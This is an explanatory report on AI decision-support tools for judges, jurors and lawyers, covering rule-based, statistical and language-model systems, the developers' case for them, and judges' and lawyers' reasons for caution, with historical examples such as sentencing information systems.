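# AI decision support for judges, jurors and lawyers: benefits, risks, and the differing standpoints of developers and practitioners

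## How software supports legal decisions, and who builds and uses it

A legal decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who still makes the decision. That person may be a judge deciding on bail, a juror weighing a witness's account, or a lawyer choosing which emails to hand to the other side. Some systems search for documents, others estimate the chance that the police will arrest a defendant again, and the newest can draft a judgment.

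Courts already have many of these tools. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, keeps a public catalogue of court technology. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) puts the total at 176 tools, most of them European, with 51 added in 2025. The catalogue's largest category, "decision support", includes software that summarises texts, extracts specific information from applications or calculates scales for sentencing and compensation. A snapshot of the catalogue from 19 February 2026, in the Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), lists 70 systems under decision support, 37 under document search and four under prediction of outcomes, though one system can belong to several categories.

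### One case, from investigation to appeal

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) identified 58 machine-learning tools that police forces and other bodies use, have tried or are still developing. Of these, 43 support police officers during investigations, for example by matching a face against a watchlist, transcribing an interview or summarising a statement. For serious offences, the Crown Prosecution Service then decides whether to charge. Its lawyers consider whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The study found two tools for this stage, both still being piloted.

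At the next stage, disclosure, the prosecution has to show the defence material that could help the defendant, and in a civil dispute the two sides exchange documents, sometimes by the million. Lawyers can sort these documents with "predictive coding", in which they mark a sample as relevant or irrelevant and the software sorts the rest by similarity to the sample. Sourdin, in *Judge v robot?*, a chapter in an Australian handbook for judges, notes that such programs pick out relevant material in a fraction of the time people would need. Although the software advises lawyers, its results also affect what material the court sees.

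At the hearing, software can transcribe testimony and assemble a chronology from the papers for the judge and the advocates. A jury then finds the facts in the Crown Court, and magistrates do so in a magistrates' court. Taka and colleagues found only one tool at the trial stage, and it too was being piloted. Help for jurors is still largely hypothetical. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), a study of scenarios about generative AI in legal conflicts, includes some in which judges and juries receive case overviews and live references to other cases while legal professionals keep the authority to decide.

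If the jury convicts the former employee, a judge passes sentence, and the English count includes no tools for this stage. An American judge might well have a risk score on file at the bail hearing or at sentencing. In England and Wales, risk prediction is used mainly after sentencing, in prison, parole and probation work. On appeal, software can advise the higher court. A report on Brazil hosted by Policy Commons (2024) describes tools that assess whether an appeal is admissible and calculate the probability of a reversal.

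Taka and colleagues suggest that tools may become less common closer to the courtroom because people are more cautious there. That may be right, but their method would produce some of this pattern anyway. They interviewed nine police officers and two legal practitioners and left out software that does not learn from data, so they were least likely to hear about the software judges use themselves. CEPEJ's catalogue, which starts from courts, lists judges among the main intended users.

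### Decision support and automated decisions

With decision support, a person receives the software's output and then decides, whereas in an automated decision the output takes legal effect without anyone deciding the individual case. Mexico's Expertius system is decision support because, according to Sourdin, it advises judges and clerks on whether a plaintiff is eligible for a pension. CEPEJ had received no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision in the justice systems it follows.

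In England, the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* allows a person accused of certain minor offences, none punishable with imprisonment, to receive an electronic offer, plead guilty online and agree to a penalty. The person is convicted on accepting, and the fine is fixed in advance by regulations. No magistrate looks at the case unless someone applies or the court acts on its own initiative, and the court can then set aside a conviction that appears unjust. *Computer says 'guilty'*, in Legal Futures, reported that the Ministry of Justice answered critics by stressing that the procedure is voluntary and that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm". That reply has some merit, since the software does not predict or weigh anything, while a minister sets the fine and the defendant chooses to accept it.

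The harder cases are those in which a person formally decides but in practice follows the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in consumer credit. A German agency, SCHUFA, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the score to banks. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. But a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the court held that producing the score was already an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could give none because it did not know how the score was calculated. Calling a score "advice" was therefore not enough to keep it outside the rules on automated decisions. However, the ruling interprets data-protection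 law and concerns lenders, so it does not settle how a court may use a risk score.

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between helping a judge to decide and helping with paperwork. Its *Recital 61* states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", and it classes software as high-risk if it assists a judge in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to the facts. The main duties for such systems begin in December 2027. In examples from the European Commission, the EU's executive, a program is high-risk if it drafts a judgment, or if it reads the facts of a case and selects the precedents that fit them. A keyword search of a precedent database counts as an ordinary search engine and is not high-risk. Transcription, case assignment and chronologies of events drawn from the evidence are also excluded. The exclusion of chronologies is open to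 doubt, since leaving out an event is a judgment about relevance.

### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of decision software uses hand-written rules. Someone rewrites a legal provision as logic or code that a computer can run, called a formalization. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, did this for a large part of the 1981 Act, using rules of the form "A if B and C". For example, a person is a British citizen if born in the United Kingdom, after the Act came into force, to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion to its conditions and prompts the user for any facts it cannot derive, such as Peter's date of birth or his father's status. It then gives an answer and, on request, the chain of rules behind it. Translating the Act required human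 choices. Read strictly, the Act makes an abandoned baby a citizen from birth, but the team used the day of discovery because the birth date may be unknown. They also had the program treat anything it could not prove as false. This worked for most exceptions but failed for foundlings, whom the Act presumes to have a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". When both parents were unknown, the program could not prove that either qualified, so it concluded that neither did and withheld the citizenship Parliament had meant to give. The team had to rewrite that condition.

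Developers build statistical models from records of earlier defendants and what happened after their release, looking for a formula that links the two. In *Man and Machine*, a review of criminal risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the machine's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's own prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is what the judge notices but the data lack, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The tool reports the formula's result, a probability, as a score or a category like "high risk". Most tools in use are simpler than the word AI suggests. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, adds up points for nine factors. The weights appear to come from a standard regression, and the tool's makers rounded them to whole numbers. COMPAS, a rival tool from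 Equivant, seems to have a similar structure, though the company publishes little about it. People choose which outcome to predict, which facts to count and where "high" begins. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard that last choice as normative, because data cannot establish whether a 35% risk of rearrest is high.

A language model takes a prompt, which consists of written instructions and often attached documents, and produces text by repeatedly estimating how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far, and adding one. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes lawyers using such models to summarise judgments, find relevant cases, review contracts and draft documents. The developer chooses the training text. Whoever configures the product writes standing instructions and may connect it to a collection of statutes or case files so that its answers cite that collection. The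 user chooses how to word the request. These choices are harder to trace than a programmer's rule, because no one wrote the specific step that produced a given sentence. A probable next word can also be false, a point CEPEJ makes about machine translation.

Developers can combine these methods. *From Text to Structure* (2023) tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could read legislation and draft the conditions and conclusions for a rule-based system, with a legal expert checking and completing the draft.

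The three kinds arrived roughly in that order. Computers first served lawyers as search tools, and LexisNexis announced online case-law search in 1973, according to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026). Sergot and colleagues wrote their nationality program in the summer of 1983 and demonstrated it in January 1984 to Home Office officials who had worked on the Act. The discussion turned to using such programs to draft laws as well as apply them. The version published in 1986 became the model for much later work, although it was, as COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* points out, a proof of concept by computer scientists, who never meant it to become a full working system. Other legal expert systems of the decade followed the same pattern of questions, an answer and a trace of the supporting rules; one worked out time limits for claims over hidden damage.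 The field's main conference began in 1987. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025) attributes the later move from logic to learning from data partly to concepts such as "reasonable doubt", which varied too much between jurisdictions for anyone to write them down once and for all. In 2017 engineers and scientists at Google introduced the transformer, the network design used in today's language models.

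### Rules, standards and errors

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule applies in a predictable and widely agreed way. For example, an appeal that arrives on day 29 of a 28-day period is late. A standard needs judgment in each case, as when a court must decide whether repaying a loan would cause a particular borrower "undue hardship". The nationality program handled dates and places of birth easily. For "good character", it assumed that the condition held and included it in the answer, so that Peter was a citizen *if* he was of good character. The reader could see that a person still had to judge his character. A language model will usually give a fluent answer to either sort of question, without showing the reader where judgment is needed. Even clear rules can give results that no judge would accept. Legal debugging tries to solve this problem by questioning an expert to locate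 the faulty condition.

Any system that sorts people or documents makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong flag, such as a "high-risk" label that leads a court to detain a defendant who would not have reoffended. A false negative is a miss, such as a "low-risk" label that leads a court to release a defendant who then commits another burglary. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If "high risk" starts at a 20% chance of reoffending instead of 45%, the label catches more people who will reoffend and also more who will not.

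Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other information should have changed the decision. For example, a judge might refuse bail because of a "high" risk score, despite undisputed evidence that the score was based on someone else's convictions. The mistake is giving too little weight to the other evidence, not following the advice as such, since the advice may be good.

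### Developers and practitioners

In this report, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, trains or configures such a system. Some are university researchers in AI and law, such as those who wrote the nationality program. Others are vendors. Taka and colleagues attribute 57% of the tools in their English and Welsh survey to outside companies, 22% to in-house teams and 9% to academic collaborations. Courts and justice ministries also build their own. The Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) reports that Brazilian courts declared 140 AI projects in 2023, across 62 of the country's 91 courts, though 77 of the projects were still in planning or early development. CEPEJ reports that public bodies implement most of the tools in its catalogue. This is consistent with the English and Welsh figures, because a court that puts a system into service may have bought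 the model inside it.

Practitioners are the judges, court clerks and lawyers who use the software's output in a case. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in judicial work. Jurors are a separate group from developers and practitioners. They may have to judge evidence that software selected or analysed, but they do not choose the software and they sit for one case.

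Developers and practitioners overlap a good deal. In a Bulgarian project in CEPEJ's catalogue, judges select the anonymised decisions used to train a model. The model then drafts judicial acts from binding case law and from further cases that appellate and cassation judges pick. These judges do part of a developer's job, as do lawyers who correct a language model's draft of a rule and court clerks who write the standing instructions for a drafting tool.

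## The developers' case for decision support

Benjamin Alarie makes the most ambitious public case for decision support. He teaches business law at the University of Toronto and runs Blue J, a tax research AI company he co-founded in 2015. In 2016 he published a short article predicting a "legal singularity". *Data-Driven Decisions in the Courtroom (with Benjamin Alarie)* (Torres, 2026) describes this as the idea that AI could eventually make the outcomes of legal disputes almost perfectly predictable. In their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Alarie and Abdi Aidid, a Toronto colleague who also worked at Blue J, expect law to reach "functional completeness", a state in which practically every legal question has an immediate and just answer. In a University of Toronto news article about the book, also titled *The Legal Singularity*, Alarie says he sees this as a continuing process of improvement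 rather than a final destination.

Most developers claim much less than this. But their arguments for giving software to judges and lawyers tend to share four premises:

1. Judges who work unaided decide similar cases differently.
2. People can state parts of the legal task precisely enough for a computer to carry them out.
3. People can measure what the computer produces and correct it.
4. A person still makes the final decision, so the software can only add information.

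If all four are true, courts risk little by trying such software and may become fairer.

### Inconsistency among judges

The best evidence comes from American asylum cases, because immigration courts assign them to judges at random. TRAC, a research centre that analyses US government records, explains in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* that a judge who hears enough randomly assigned cases gets about the same mix of strong and weak claims as a colleague in the same court. If their grant rates still differ widely, the merits of the claims cannot be the reason.

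Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed 140,000 decisions that 225 immigration judges made over four and a half years. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Large differences were common in that court, where half of the judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the average. If the average were 40%, for example, half of the judges would be below 20% or above 60%.

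Experiments can go further by giving every participant the same case. In an anchoring experiment, researchers vary one number in the file, such as the sentence the prosecutor asks for, and compare the sentences participants choose. Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki pooled studies of this kind in 2021 and concluded that prominent numbers influence damages and prison terms, though several factors may moderate the effect. Lawyers are not unusual in being influenced this way. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, an analysis of 2,601 results from across the behavioural sciences, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. But the effect was smaller or absent when the number was present and nobody asked participants to consider it. In court, most numbers come from someone with a reason for proposing them. A judge who moves towards the prosecutor's figure may be making a mistake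 or treating the figure as information about how serious the offence is.

Judges may also use less information than they say they do. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, studied how English magistrates choose between unconditional bail, bail with conditions and custody. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Under this rule, a bad answer on one factor could not be outweighed by good answers elsewhere. Dhami later found a similar pattern in two British courts. An older study found that judges claimed to consider charges, criminal history, employment and local ties when setting bail, but followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively.

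The evidence that judges use shortcuts is weaker than the asylum figures. *On the complexity of traffic judges decisions* did not reproduce Dhami's result. In that study, a model that weighed all the factors described the judges' decisions at least as well as the shortcut, although the shortcut came close with only a fraction of the information. When two models fit almost equally well, the decisions alone cannot show which is closer to the judge's reasoning. A shortcut may also be good; the Public Safety Assessment itself uses only nine factors. The more serious problem is that a defendant who is told the court considered everything cannot tell which facts to contest.

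None of this shows that courts need software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that some variation reflects a difference in values: a lenient judge accepts more reoffending to jail fewer harmless people, and a strict judge makes the opposite choice. Differing values can hardly excuse a range from 5% to 88% under one legal test. But Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more independent appeals, not quotas. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* reports that disparities fell somewhat after the immigration courts improved training, mentoring and supervision. By 2016 the disparities had risen markedly again, while the backlog grew and the administration pushed for faster decisions. The training and supervision measures seem to have worked for a while, and nobody has shown that software would have worked for longer.

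### Law that a computer can apply

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language for turning legislation into code. The three researchers worked at Inria, a French public research institute for computing, and at Microsoft Research. They argue that some laws are "algorithms in disguise", including those on tax, family benefits, pensions and fines. One of their examples is Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets a person who sells a home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from taxable income if they owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. For many married couples the limit is $500,000. Once someone has established the facts, applying these rules takes only comparison and arithmetic.

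Governments already use computers to apply such laws, sometimes badly. After a French attempt to modernise military pay, some soldiers' families received three cents. In the United States, an error in the tax authority's software gave nearly a million people the wrong pandemic payment, or none. When Merigoux and colleagues translated the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the government's official program. This is good evidence for the premise, at least for benefits and tax, where a government that does not adopt code lawyers can check will usually rely on code they cannot check.

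The team limits its claim to laws that leave little room for interpretation. Even with these laws, someone has to decide how the words apply to the facts. The main objection in *Ex Machina Lex* is that legal rules are incomplete where they meet unstructured facts, as when a court must decide whether a worker counts as an employee. The same problem arises under Section 121, where a couple who spend half the year in each of two houses may dispute which one is their "principal residence", and the program cannot start until someone decides. Catala also counts durations in days, so its user has to specify what "two years" means.

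Alarie's version of the premise covers far more law, because it relies on statistics instead of written rules. He adopted the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s idea that law is about predicting what courts will do, and noticed that machine learning is a technology for prediction. A model trained on enough past cases might then predict how courts will apply a vague standard, even if no one has defined that standard.

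The developers' main demonstration concerns the economic substance doctrine, which American courts use to decide whether a transaction had a real purpose beyond saving tax. According to *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), a critique of the legal singularity, Alarie and Aidid report that their models predict the outcomes of these cases with more than 90% accuracy. Blue J's *Ask AI Podcast* describes the figure more loosely, as 90% accuracy in predicting case outcomes.

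Markou replies that such a model learns how courts have treated similar facts, but not how a court extends a precedent to a new situation or breaks with it. A single ruling can overturn a line of older cases, but one more case in the training data may barely change a model. He also thinks some uncertainty is useful because it lets legal categories adapt as society changes. These objections matter less to a tax adviser, who wants to know what a court will probably do, than to a judge, who has to decide what the court should do.

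### Measuring the output and correcting it

A developer can run a program on thousands of past cases, count the mistakes and change the program for everyone at once, which nobody can do with a judge. Merigoux and colleagues hope that citizens and advocacy groups will use Catala to audit the rules that governments apply to them. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's September 2026 interview *From legal scarcity to legal abundance*, Alarie says that many criticisms of the legal singularity were "empirical questions" about what computers could do, and that ChatGPT made them "seem quaint". He is largely right about the critics who said that computers could never do legal work.

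Measurement also requires a view of what a good decision is. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that anyone who says AI improves judging must already have an ideal of judging in mind. Her own ideal draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes human virtues as well as legal knowledge. A developer who rejects that ideal still needs a standard for a good decision. A court can check whether a defendant released on bail came back for the hearing, but no later event shows whether an award of damages was right.

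Developers often measure agreement with past decisions instead. The 90% figure for tax cases measures this agreement, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often each side wins. If taxpayers lost nine cases out of ten, a program that always predicted a loss would also score 90%.

Past decisions are also an awkward benchmark because a developer who says that judges are inconsistent cannot then treat their decisions as the right answers. Buckland, in *AI, Judges and Judgement*, gives the example of a tool trained on asylum decisions by judges who were biased against applicants from Chad. The tool would learn the bias and apply it to new applicants. In one simulation of bail decisions, a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges. Averaging over many judges removes some of their individual quirks, but it cannot remove a prejudice that most of them shared.

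### The judge's final say

Alarie says the technology should not replace legal professionals, but would give judges more information "to better exercise their discretion". On this view, bad advice does little harm because the judge can ignore it.

In *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 6)*, a summary of the book's chapter on courts, Alarie's own company, Blue J, states that judges will have to explain differences between their decisions and the AI's predictions. A judge who agrees with the prediction has nothing extra to explain, so agreeing is easier on a busy day. Such a duty might do some good in a court like Miami's, but it does more than add information. Anchoring is a problem here too, because if a prosecutor's number can raise or lower a sentence, the AI's number probably can as well.

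Markou adds that discretion moves to the people who choose the training data, the facts a model uses and the thresholds it applies. The judge's final say does not cover those choices, and the judge may not know that anyone made them.

So far, judges have not simply deferred to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of such a score, in which judges followed the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation about 70% of the time. Their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases without the score. This offers some reassurance about excessive deference, but is disappointing for anyone who expected better decisions.

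The most important of the four premises is that people can measure and correct the output. Training and appeals can also reduce inconsistency, so software needs some advantage over them, most plausibly that it can be tested on a large scale. Without testing, a more consistent tool might only repeat the same mistake for every defendant. Testing also matters for the judge's final say, because a judge who does not know when a tool tends to be wrong has little basis for overruling it. The developers' case is therefore strongest for calculations like those under Section 121, where a lawyer can check the answer against the text, and weakest for decisions that have no agreed test of success.

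### Backlog, cost and access to justice

Developers also argue that many people get no decision, or get one too late. In *Superjustice*, Becher and Alarie (2026) describe courts as backlogged and legal services as unaffordable, and want justice to become a service that everyone can use. Aidid blames part of the cost on research. Even when a lawyer suspects the answer to a question, the client pays for the hours the lawyer needs to become sure enough to give advice.

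Some practitioners agree. Buckland, a former British justice secretary who also sat as a part-time judge, notes that the Crown Court in England and Wales ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases. He thinks a trained clerk or a sophisticated program could handle thousands of routine matters, and that AI could help people who cannot afford a lawyer.

These arguments would hold even if every judge were consistent and excellent. Markou accepts that courts are slow, expensive and harder for poorer people to use, but objects that the proposed solution shifts power into procurement and vendor contracts, which are less open to the public than a courtroom. The benefits may also be uneven. Blue J expects greater certainty to produce more settlements, which would leave judges with the cases that raise the hardest questions of value. Software would then shorten court queues mainly by keeping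 easier disputes out of court, and would help judges least with the cases that remained.

### What different developers want

The academics behind Catala want official programs to match the law and want outsiders to be able to check this, which requires code that other people can read. They designed the language with lawyers, who preferred long, readable keywords to the compact notation that programmers like.

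Companies need customers and may have reasons to keep their methods private, as Equivant largely does with COMPAS. Blue J began with software for tax, labour and employment law, and now uses language models to answer difficult tax questions from a large library of tax sources. The company also says its products could help the judiciary become more consistent and less biased. Alarie studies the legal singularity and also heads Blue J, which would gain from it. His argument may still be right, but the company's experience with tax questions is weak evidence for claims about asylum or sentencing.

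Public bodies usually have a policy to carry out. Virginia's legislature introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. A later simulation, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, suggested that judges who always followed the tool would have imposed shorter sentences and fewer prison terms, but that reoffending would have risen slightly. A legislature may reasonably accept that increase, though a judge who has to sign the release order may see it differently. Courts that build their own tools can also use them to guide lower courts. In the Bulgarian project, for example, higher-court judges pick cases that shape the draft before a trial judge has written anything.

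## The practitioners' case for caution

Many judges begin their case for caution by pointing out that a trial judge who receives a drafted judgment still has to sign it. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held three focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One participant said that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name" and so have to check all of it. Official guidance on AI for the UK judiciary contains the same principle.

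These judges saw uses for software in almost every part of their work, from proofreading to analysing a court's own data, but they were cautious about using it to decide cases or give the reasons for their decisions. Lawyers share some of these concerns but also have duties to their clients.

### Why judges want to decide for themselves

Judges often say that every case is unique and that they must decide each one on its own facts. If this were strictly true, records of past cases could not help with a new one. Tata, Wilson and Hutton (1996), in *Representations of Knowledge and Discretionary Decision-Making by Decision-Support Systems*, reject this view with an argument that Roger Hood made in 1962. Hood wrote that judges and magistrates value their experience of sentencing, which can help only if earlier cases resemble later ones in some respects.

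The harder question is which cases count as similar. Most sentencing software starts with the legal name of the offence and then adds details. Tata and colleagues, who designed a system with Scottish judges, came to doubt that judges think this way. They believed that judges see a case as a whole and recognise a familiar kind of situation. A hungry teenager who takes food from an unlocked kitchen and a man who breaks into a widow's bedroom at night may both have committed burglary, but knowing the sentence for one would help a judge little in deciding the sentence for the other. A judge's objection to how a program groups cases is more useful than the objection that no two cases are alike.

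Judges also want the reasons in a judgment to be their own. UK Supreme Court judges usually write their own judgments. An assistant may prepare a chronology, but one judge described going back to the individual documents before writing. Another participant feared that people who rely on AI summaries would stop doing this and miss the document that does not fit. Writing can also expose a bad decision. One judge said that if a line of logic leads to a result that looks wrong, something has gone badly wrong with the logic. A judge who picks the result and leaves the reasons to software loses that chance to notice the mistake.

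How much caution is needed depends on the court. The facts are usually settled by the time of an appeal, and one judge called setting them out "extremely tedious". A trial judge has to work out who is telling the truth, and the judges would not delegate that to AI. Several also believed that being heard by a person helps the loser accept the result. On appeal, the judges valued disagreement within the panel. The Supreme Court typically sits with five judges, and one participant asked how anyone could show that an AI's answer was better than a 3–2 decision with different reasoning on each side.

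Judicial independence means that nobody outside the appeal process tells a judge how to decide a case. Software can weaken it without anyone giving an order, because whoever chooses the data and categories may influence thousands of decisions. Judges had already seen a form of central control in the United States, where government-appointed commissions wrote numerical guidelines that set a narrow range of penalties for each category of offence. According to Tata and colleagues, judges disliked the guidelines because they left so little discretion.

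Judges also distinguish between what courts usually do and what the law requires. If most judges in one region jail first-time shoplifters for a month, it does not follow that a month is the right sentence. A defendant can appeal, and the appeal court can rule that the local practice is too harsh. A table of average sentences lacks the authority that this ruling has over the judges below. The same objection applies when developers test their programs by how often they agree with past decisions, because those decisions may not be what the law requires.

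### Lawyers' duties to clients and courts

A lawyer has to pursue the best lawful result for one client, and knowing the legal rules is only part of the job. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010) draws on interviews that Leith and John Morison conducted with barristers, who argue cases in court. The barristers valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of legal rules, because knowing procedure let them move a client's case forward. They also worried about facts, since a clever legal argument does little for a client who is lying. One said that the success of almost every case depended on the judge.

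When the law does matter, each side may pay someone to dispute it. A barrister who handled licensing cases said businesses would still fight over tiny points even though courts had defined every word of the statute. Leith finds the idea of two lawyers waving rival printouts at a judge ludicrous. But a forecast could be useful before a case reaches court. Many cases settle just before the hearing, after an advocate has pointed out the weaknesses in the client's position, and a good prediction might allow that conversation to happen months earlier. The lawyer would still need to know whether the prediction accounted for the particular judge and the client's credibility.

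Lawyers also have to check what they file. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed American federal judges and published their comments. One judge did not care whether lawyers used AI, searched Google or called a cousin, as long as the arguments had merit and the cases were real. Another, with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at a time, was unlikely to notice an invented case unless the opposing lawyer pointed it out. Much of the checking in that court therefore falls to the opposing lawyer, whose client presumably pays for it. Several judges also complained that people without lawyers were using AI to produce long, sophisticated-looking documents with little legal basis, which still have to be answered.

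Confidentiality is a separate problem. A lawyer who pastes a client's statement into a public chatbot may be disclosing it to the company that runs the service. Some judges have the same worry about court papers, and one lets staff use AI only inside Westlaw or Lexis, the large legal databases. A British judge replied that web searches already raise privacy problems. They do, but a search term usually reveals less than an uploaded file. Courts and law firms can solve much of this problem by buying a closed system. The need to check the software's output is harder to remove, because the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its contents however good the software is.

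### What judges needed and what researchers built

Philip Leith began a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981 and became one of their harshest critics. In a 1998 article, *The Judge and the Computer*, he asked what kind of decision support would be best for judges. He complained, then and again in 2010, that researchers had started from the machine they wanted to build and had never properly studied what its users needed.

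Leith traces the mistake to earlier programs in medicine and science. Mycin, developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on which drug to give for an infection. It worked in the laboratory, within a very small area of medicine, but doctors did not use it on the wards. Edward Shortliffe, who led its development, concluded that experts decide for themselves how to work and ignore a tool that does not help them do it. The team behind Dendral, a chemistry program, admitted that users did not always report back, and said this was partly "one sign of a successful application". Leith thinks it more likely meant that nobody was using the program.

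A British example was CASE, which David Bainbridge designed for magistrates. The program checked whether a proposed sentence was lawful and showed the pattern of penalties for theft and burglary, using 600 cases from four courts. Bainbridge expected that magistrates who no longer had to remember the rules could concentrate on matters of discretion, such as what a sentence was meant to achieve. CASE never got past the demonstration stage. Leith argues that the program offered magistrates help where they needed it least, because technical law was not the difficult part of their work.

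Funding also encouraged researchers to build the wrong things. The Alvey Programme, a British government scheme for computing research in the 1980s, spent £200 million and strongly supported expert systems. Leith believes lawyers would have gained more from better search engines and citation tools. By 2000, he writes, most people in the field had lowered their expectations and replaced the term "legal expert system" with "decision support system".

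Leith was not a neutral observer, having publicly fought the researchers behind the nationality program since 1986, and he concedes that his tone was perhaps "less measured" than it might have been. Some of his judgments are also out of date. In 2010 he listed natural language processing among the Alvey subjects that had failed to become central to computing, but it has since become central through language models. His question about users' needs is still a good one, though. When Jaitley and colleagues asked American federal judges how they used AI, the most common answer was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). These uses are much closer to the search tools that Leith wanted than to a program that reasons like a judge.

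### Sentencing information systems

A sentencing information system is a database of past sentences. The judge enters details of the offence and the offender, and the system shows the range of penalties that the court has imposed in similar cases. A search might find 40 robberies by first offenders, most with sentences of three to five years, but the system would not recommend a particular sentence. Tata and colleagues therefore call such systems descriptive, though they think a judge would probably want good reasons for going outside a well-established range.

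These systems looked like a compromise judges could accept. Governments wanted more consistent sentences, and a database could encourage consistency without the restrictions of numerical guidelines. Anthony Doob and Norman Park built an early system in Canada, which ran for six years in British Columbia, Manitoba, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland. By 1990 only Saskatchewan still had it, and in its last years that version used only information from the Court of Appeal.

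Doob gave two main reasons why judges had made too little use of the system. First, Canadian judges had little interest in current court practice, especially in numerical form, and their legal tradition gave it no weight. Second, any authority in sentencing came from the Court of Appeal, and the database had no institutional authority of its own. What happened to the Saskatchewan version fits this explanation, since it kept the data that judges had a legal reason to follow.

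John Hogarth's system ran in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. The IT director there told Tata and colleagues that its designers had not consulted judges enough, particularly at the start, and that judges did not find the information helpful. Collecting the data and running a powerful mainframe were also very expensive. Uri Schild, who was developing his own sentencing software, criticised the system for describing cases with too few characteristics and for running out of cases quickly.

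Fixing one of those faults can worsen the other. If a database holds 1,000 burglaries and each detail the judge adds leaves one case in five, three details leave only eight. With fewer details, the judge gets more cases, but they are less alike. Schild blamed the shortage of cases partly on the lack of a hierarchy among the variables. A hierarchy might let a program drop a minor detail, such as the time of day, before a major one, such as whether anyone was hurt, but someone would have to decide which details were minor.

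New South Wales had more success. Its system, begun in 1988, combined penalty statistics with sentencing law and summaries of appeal judgments. The Judicial Commission, a permanent body chaired by the state's Chief Justice, ran the system and trained judges. One of the Commission's main functions was to help courts sentence consistently without limiting their discretion. It reported that users liked the system and that log-ins were rising steadily. However, the Commission was reporting on its own system, and log-in counts could not show whether judges had changed any sentences. By 1996 nobody had systematically evaluated the system.

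### The Scottish system and the limits of judicial ownership

The Scottish system began when the Lord Justice-Clerk, Scotland's second most senior judge, saw the New South Wales system demonstrated at a conference in Canada and thought the High Court might benefit from something similar. He approached the University of Strathclyde, where Tata, Wilson and Hutton worked. A feasibility study ran from June 1993 to January 1995, and the researchers worked with the judges on how to describe cases. In November 1995 the courts administration began funding a first phase that would introduce the system to up to thirteen judges.

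Scotland's experience suggests that involving judges in a system does not guarantee their support, so a lack of judicial involvement may not fully explain the failure in British Columbia. In 1996 Tata and colleagues described judicial support as generally strong, and were more concerned about money and the lack of a body like the Judicial Commission to defend the system against critics. But in work published in 1998 and 2000, Cyrus Tata found that judges hesitated to endorse even the systems they had started and owned.

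This finding is a problem for the theory that giving judges ownership of a system removes their resistance to it. Judges who ask for a system and help design it cannot complain that outsiders imposed it, so if they still hold back, something other than a lack of consultation must be putting them off.

One possible explanation is that endorsing a system differs from using it. A judge who looks up the usual range in private can ignore it. Once the court formally adopts the system, a defence lawyer can ask why a client received six years when the range ends at five, and a newspaper can ask why someone else received two. The range then starts to gain the kind of authority that judges reserve for appeal courts. A judge could want the information without wanting sentences to be judged against it. It is also possible that a few senior judges were enthusiastic about the system but the court as a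 whole never committed to it.

Judges do not always reject such systems. The one in New South Wales succeeded, but it had a permanent institution behind it, appeal judgments alongside the statistics, and a Chief Justice in charge, so it is impossible to tell from its success which of these mattered most. Legal authority does not guarantee that a program will be used. In 1996 the US Sentencing Commission stopped maintaining ASSYST, software for calculating sentences under the federal guidelines, after informal surveys suggested that probation officers seldom used it.

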